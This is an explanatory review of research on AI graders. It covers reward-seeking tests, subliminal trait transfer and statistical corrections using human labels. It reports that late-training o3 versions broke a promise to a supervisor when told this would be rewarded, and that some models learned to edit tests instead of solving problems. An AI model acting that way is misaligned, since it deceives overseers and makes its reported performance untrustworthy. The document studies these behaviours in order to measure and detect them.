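If related models share blind spots, a model should correct more of another model's mistakes when the two come from different families. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by adding misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that leading experts recommend option B. One model gave its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which had no warning about the cue, read the question and the first model's response before giving the final answer.

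The table shows the percentage of final answers that were correct under four types of cue. The last row averages the results for five reviewers: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Kimi-K2.5.

| Models | Majority opinion | Expert opinion | Irrelevant detail | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B alone | 83.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, then Qwen2.5-72B | 83.5 | 74.0 | 92.7 | 72.5 |
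| Qwen2.5-72B, then GPT-4o | 88.7 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4o alone | 81.0 | 78.0 | 93.5 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, then a model from another family | 60.0 | 65.0 | 87.4 | 75.2 |

With the expert cue, the same-family pair was right 74.0% of the time and the pair with GPT-4o was right 82.8% of the time. This is consistent with shared blind spots, but the pairs started with different models, so the second models weren't correcting the same answers. GPT-4o is also less swayed by the expert cue than Qwen is, and the 78.0% it scored on its own accounts for most of the improvement over Qwen alone. A fairer test would have given Qwen2.5-72B's answers to reviewers of similar ability from inside and outside the Qwen family.

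The other results don't support a general rule. The same-family pair did better than the GPT-4o pair when the cue was the user's opinion, and most reviewers from other families made the answers worse under the majority and expert cues. Kimi-K2.5 was right 82.0% of the time with the expert cue alone but only 50.0% after reading Qwen's reasoning. Qwen's incorrect arguments seem to have changed its answers. Each reviewer's figure is based on 200 questions, so gaps of a few points mean little, but Kimi's 32-point fall is much too large to be chance.

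The best reviewer therefore depended on the kind of mistake. Wang and colleagues chose a reviewer for each cue partly by measuring how well it had corrected Qwen on other questions, which was a much better guide than model family. On new questions, this raised average accuracy over the four cues from 80.5% for Qwen alone to 88.4%, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o was always the reviewer.

### Sharing a grader's taste or seeking its approval

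A student model that has learned its teacher's preferences will write in much the same way whichever model grades it. Another might infer what its current grader rewards and write to match. Both can earn the same scores, but only the second should change its behavior when its beliefs about the grader change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this second tendency reward-seeking and tests for it by changing those beliefs.

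They fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, style guides and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python), while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents swap the two preferences. None of the documents describes how a model behaves, so the copies have no behavior to imitate. The measure is

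R(grader wants f, users want the alternative) − R(grader wants the alternative, users want f)

where R is how often the model's code has feature f. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. In early trials, the documents described only one party's wishes, and this didn't work because the models assumed that everyone else wanted the same thing.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

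They then studied versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish a programming task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Told the reverse |
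|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the largest change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. Its honesty seems to have depended heavily on what it thought would earn a reward.

Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on programming tasks where they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problem. When the models chose between comprehensions and loops, their average shift toward the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

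Højmark and colleagues studied a single o3 training run and mostly used short programming tasks. The documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, though this can't easily explain why the effect grew during training.

A student can be reward-seeking even if it is unrelated to its grader. Reward-seeking also makes swapping the grader a weaker check, because the student may keep its advantage if it can tell what the new grader rewards. Shao and colleagues report no test of this kind for DR Tulu-8B, which was rewarded in training for satisfying GPT-4.1-mini. That training could have given it a fixed style or a habit of working out what the grader rewards, and we can't tell which from its scores.

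### Traits hidden in numbers and scores

Teachers can also pass on preferences through text that doesn't seem to express them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B, and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher that it loves cats, have it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and throw away any output that contains anything else. A student fine-tuned on the remaining numbers becomes more likely to name the cat as its favorite animal.

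The effect is much stronger when teacher and student start from the same base model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that preferred cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while the Llama student did so in only a few percent. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found a similar limit for letter counting. It trained students on answers to ordinary questions from a Qwen teacher that had learned to count letters. A student from the same base model became better at counting letters, but a student built on Nvidia's Nemotron did not improve, scoring 9.8% before training and 9.5% after.

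Nief and colleagues cite the hypothesis that a model's tokens are entangled, so making one number more likely also makes certain unrelated words more likely. Two copies of the same model would share these entanglements, but a different model might not. A shared base model may matter less for ordinary prose, since *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which traits passed between model families through natural language.

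The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only when they used LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to a model's parameters instead of changing all of them. They trained one Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, with Qwen's standard opening instructions included. The student then mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with those instructions and 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% before training. Such hidden traits may therefore disappear when a developer trains or uses a model differently.

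A grader can pass on a preference in a similar way without writing anything. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral Qwen student wrote several number sequences for each prompt, and a copy of the same model, told to love a certain animal, graded them. The grader preferred the sequence whose probability the instruction raised most. Training on these choices generally increased the student's preference for the grader's animal, and training on the reversed choices reduced it. The effect was weak for pandas.

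In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) looked for the same effect in the kind of reinforcement learning used to train HuatuoGPT-3, which compares the scores of several answers to one prompt. The student wrote numbers or invented syllables, and the grader's score was the probability it gave to that text. Of 48 combinations of models, animals and types of text, 17 showed clear transfer, but the changes were tiny. A typical one altered the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7%, and students hardly changed which animal they named. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the grader came from another model family. Using the same method, they also found that graders that favored rude or harsh answers could affect what students wrote.

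These findings are relevant to the version of DR Tulu-8B trained with Qwen3-8B as its grader, because student and grader started as the same model. But that grader judged whether answers met written criteria, which probably gives hidden preferences less influence than scoring text by its probability. In the main version, the teacher and grader were OpenAI models and the student came from Alibaba, so we expect little transfer of this kind.

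### No sign of deliberate coordination

None of these experiments shows a student and a grader coordinating. Similar training data is enough to explain the shared errors. The o3 versions acted on predictions of what a grader would favor, but no grader cooperated with them. In the experiments with hidden traits, researchers gave the teachers and graders their preferences and arranged for students to learn from those models.

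To demonstrate coordination, researchers would have to show that a student includes a feature because it expects a related grader to reward it, and that the grader rewards the feature because it takes it as a sign of a related student. Magistrali and colleagues' results suggest that even a simple choice between two answers can carry a hidden preference, so a grader might be able to pursue its own aims through its verdicts. But Li and colleagues' graders couldn't reliably recognize their students' answers, which would make coordination hard to sustain. Researchers could test for coordination by changing what each model believes about the other, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about the grader, and checking whether the student's answers and the grader's verdicts both change.

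## Correcting a grader with a small set of human labels

Graders from different companies can make the same mistakes, so checking a student's score eventually requires human judgments. A developer can have experts label a few hundred answers, measure the average difference between the grader's verdicts and theirs, and adjust the grader's average over the full test by that amount. Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed it into a general method for using machine-learning output in research.

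### The corrected score

The corrected score is

F(N) + [H(n) − F(n)]

where F(N) is the grader's average over N items that nobody has labelled, and F(n) and H(n) are the grader's and the experts' averages over n labelled items. An item can be a paired comparison, which counts as 1 if the small model wins and 0 if it loses, or an answer with a mark. The variance of the corrected score is

Var(f)/N + Var(h − f)/n

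where f is the grader's verdict on an item and h is the experts'. With thousands of grader verdicts, Var(f)/N is tiny. The precision then depends on the number of labels and on how much the gap between experts and grader varies from item to item. A grader that gives every answer one mark too many is easy to correct, but one that makes unpredictable errors is not.

The labelled items must be a random sample from the same pool as the others. If a grader overrates long answers and the developer gives the experts only short ones, the measured gap between the grader's scores and the experts' will be too small, and the student will keep some of its unearned lead. The developer must also settle on a grader before using the labels, because rewriting its instructions until it matches the labelled items would shrink the gap on those items more than on the rest.

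Suppose a grader compares a small model with a large one on 5,000 prompts and picks the small model on 62% of them. Experts then label another 200 comparisons from the same pool, and the grader judges these too.

| | Grader prefers small model | Grader prefers large model |
|---|---|---|
| Experts prefer small model | 84 | 18 |
| Experts prefer large model | 42 | 56 |

On these 200 items, the small model wins 63% according to the grader and 51% according to the experts. The corrected win rate is 62 + (51 − 63) = 50%, so the small model's lead disappears.

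The grader and the experts disagree on 60 of the 200 items, or 30%. The variance of h − f is therefore 0.30 − 0.12², or about 0.286, and the standard error of the corrected win rate is about 3.8 percentage points. The experts' 51% alone has a standard error of 3.5 points, so in this case the developer would have got a more precise result by ignoring the grader.

The uncorrected 62% has a 95% interval of only about 61% to 63%, which excludes the experts' figure. More prompts would narrow that interval without making it more accurate.

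### Giving the grader less weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid the loss of precision by multiplying the grader's contribution by a weight λ:

H(n) + λ · [F(N) − F(n)]

With λ = 0, this is the experts' average alone, and with λ = 1 it is the original correction. The best weight is

λ = Cov(h, f) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(f)]

so a grader whose verdicts follow the experts' closely gets a high weight, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to theirs gets none. In the example, λ is about 0.41 and the corrected win rate is 50.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points. The 5,000 grader verdicts have made the 200 labels about as informative as 238 labels would be without a grader.

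This correction adjusts an average, whereas the calibration that Li and colleagues tested for preference leakage adjusts individual verdicts. It works whether the grader's bias comes from style, family preference or shared errors, but it doesn't show which one is responsible. It also has to be repeated for each model, because a gap measured on other models' answers would miss any bias that applies only to the grader's own student.

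### At most twice the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a grader can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half when it is no better at judging a task than the tested model is at doing it. They assume that experts and grader both give yes-or-no verdicts, that the labelled items are a random sample, and that the correction is unbiased and uses only the verdicts, not the content of the answers.

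Their proof describes the grader and the model with three numbers: the model's true score b, the probability p that the grader accepts a good answer, and the probability q that it rejects a bad one. The Cramér–Rao bound, a standard limit on how precise an unbiased estimate can be, shows that no other correction of this kind has a lower variance than the weighted one above. However many verdicts the grader supplies, they can multiply the value of the labels by at most

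1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the experts' verdicts and the grader's.

Dorner and colleagues then look for the highest possible ρ² when the grader agrees with the experts on at least half the items but on no more than b. For any given agreement and b, ρ² is highest when the grader either accepts every bad answer (q = 0) or rejects them all (q = 1). ρ² is at most 1/9 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, so 1/(1 − ρ²) is at most 2.

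Suppose a student model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the grader judges 90 of those 100 answers correctly. In the best case, the grader rejects all 10 wrong answers, and its 10 mistakes are all rejections of right answers, so half of its 20 rejections are false alarms. Each human label is then worth 1.8 human labels used without a grader. This figure approaches 2 as the student's and grader's error rates both approach zero.

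High agreement alone doesn't make a grader useful. A grader that accepted 90% of the same student's answers at random would be unbiased on average and would agree with the experts 82% of the time. But its verdicts would contain no information about which answers were wrong, so it wouldn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

Real graders mostly stayed below the limit, even when they were stronger than the tested model. Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B as graders on MMLU, with each grader's own answers as the answer key. The factor exceeded 2 only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, GPT-4's verdicts never doubled the value of the experts' labels, though they came close for some models. Earlier studies they cite rarely found gains above 50%.

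The factor-of-two result doesn't directly cover the invented example, because the grader's 70% agreement is higher than the small model's 51% win rate. This will be common with win rates, which are near 50% when two models are close. The limit based on ρ still holds. Here ρ is about 0.41, so 200 labels combined with unlimited grader verdicts would give an estimate no more precise than about 240 labels alone. For two evenly matched models and a grader that errs equally in both directions, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1, so the grader would have to agree with the experts on more than about 85% of comparisons to reduce the number of labels needed by over half.

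Confirming small differences therefore still takes many human labels. Estimating a win rate near 50% to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,400. Using the grader in the example would reduce that to about 2,000. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning the number of labels.

A grader that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model could save up to three quarters of the human labels. Letting the grader report a probability instead of a yes or no also helped in Dorner and colleagues' tests, but it still saved less than half of the labels when Llama-3.1-405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) replaces human labels with verdicts from three or more imperfect sources. The method assumes that the sources' errors are independent once features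 such as difficulty are taken into account, which is doubtful for graders trained on similar data. The paper describes human labels as preferable where researchers can collect them.

### When the student is better than its grader

If a small specialist is better than its grader at a task, the grader may be unable to mark it reliably. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and the grader, which uses its own answers as the key, gets 80 right. Student A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, for a true score of 85. Student B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, for a true score of 95. The grader gives A 95, because A agrees with it on those 80 questions and on 15 that they both get wrong. It gives B only 85, because B shares just 5 of its errors. The grader therefore ranks A above B, even though B is better.

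Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens on two-option questions when every model being graded is right wherever the grader is right. Under this condition, the grader can increase the value of human labels by at most 12.5%. Real models do not fit the condition exactly. When Llama-3-70B's answers were used as the answer key for ten leading models on MMLU, the models' order changed a great deal but did not fully reverse.

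Experiments with finance experts show how much a grader depends on knowing the answer. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with full solutions, each taking about an hour to write and check. Six models answered these and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers. The researchers measured agreement between graders and annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. When GPT-4o chose between a right and a wrong answer with its own solution as a reference, kappa fell to 0.16 on the questions it couldn't answer.

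Giving the grader an expert's solution largely fixed this. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 could grade better with an expert's solution than GPT-4o could without one. But a wrong reference made grading worse even on questions that GPT-4o could answer, where kappa was 0.69 with an expert's solution, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Model-written references are therefore risky. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

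The factor-of-two result applies only when judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. That may be true when GPT-4 Turbo prefers the fine-tuned Gemma's answers to its own, at least on prompts that require specialist knowledge. It probably isn't true of HealthBench, because physicians have already decided what a good answer should contain. GPT-4.1 can check whether an answer recommends urgent care without having to determine when urgent care is necessary.

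If a developer will use a test many times, it may be better for experts to write reference solutions than to label answers. A reference solution helps the grader mark every model's answer to a question, while a label covers only one answer or one pair of answers. Some labels are still needed to measure the grader's remaining bias.

### Who should supply the labels

The correction moves the grader's average toward the labellers' average, so any mistakes the labellers make carry over into the corrected score. Lay raters are a poor choice for specialist answers, since confident style misled the crowd workers who compared imitation models with ChatGPT. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit also applies to crowd workers. If a crowd's majority vote is less accurate than the tested model, its verdicts are also biased and need correcting.

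Experts also disagree with each other. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, all three annotators gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of answers, and the researchers excluded the 14% with no clear majority. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria. Random labelling mistakes pull the measured win rate toward 50%. If a model should win 60% of comparisons and experts get a fifth of them wrong at random, they will report 56%. Having several experts label each item reduces this error, but the same budget then covers fewer items.

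Expert disagreement also limits how accurate a grader can appear. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines the GPT-4.1 grader's macro F1 of 0.709, where 1 is perfect. Macro F1 averages the grader's performance on criteria that physicians consider met and on those they consider unmet. Physicians score 0.57 to 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme. On 52 cases in *JHealthBench-L*, newer graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 on a similar measure, below the physicians' 0.728.

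In other fields, graders' agreement with experts varies. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), experts agreed with the grader 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. In *LexRubric* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B agreed with three legal experts on 79% of rubric items, with a kappa of 0.589. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three graders agreed with finance experts on 84.8% of items on average (kappa 0.694), more than the experts agreed with one another (81.1%). If graders and experts accept about the same share of items, kappa is close to ρ. Using the grader's labels alongside the human ones would then be equivalent to having at most about 1.5 times as many human labels in the legal case and 1.9 times as many in the financial one.

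Where graders and experts differ, the graders are often too generous. In *CalibratedRubric* (2026), graders accepted between 56% and 63% of items on a test where humans accepted 47%. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes mathematics solutions that follow a plausible path but miss a required step. In some cases the grader identified the key error and still gave too many marks. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), which compares four graders with human experts over 70,000 ratings, also finds inflated scores. The graders were reliable on how informative a reply was, but less reliable on empathy, safety and relevance.

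Human labels are still needed when a grader is stable or a panel of graders is unanimous. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small graders mark each of 300 answers three times. Llama-3-8B gave the same mark all three times on 97% of answers, but its marks correlated at only 0.275 with the average of nine people's marks and were 23 points too high out of 100. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) finds that clarifying a rubric without human labels makes graders agree more with one another but not with people.

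A grader that does well in a validation study may not do as well on a new student's answers. To validate its grader, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had three senior physicians mark 159 answers, all written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The grader passes if it agrees with the physicians about as well as they agree with one another. That is a sensible standard for general accuracy, but answers from one model can't show whether the grader favors another. To detect preference leakage, the experts would have to label answers from both the grader's own student and the larger model that the student is supposed to beat, without knowing which model wrote each answer.
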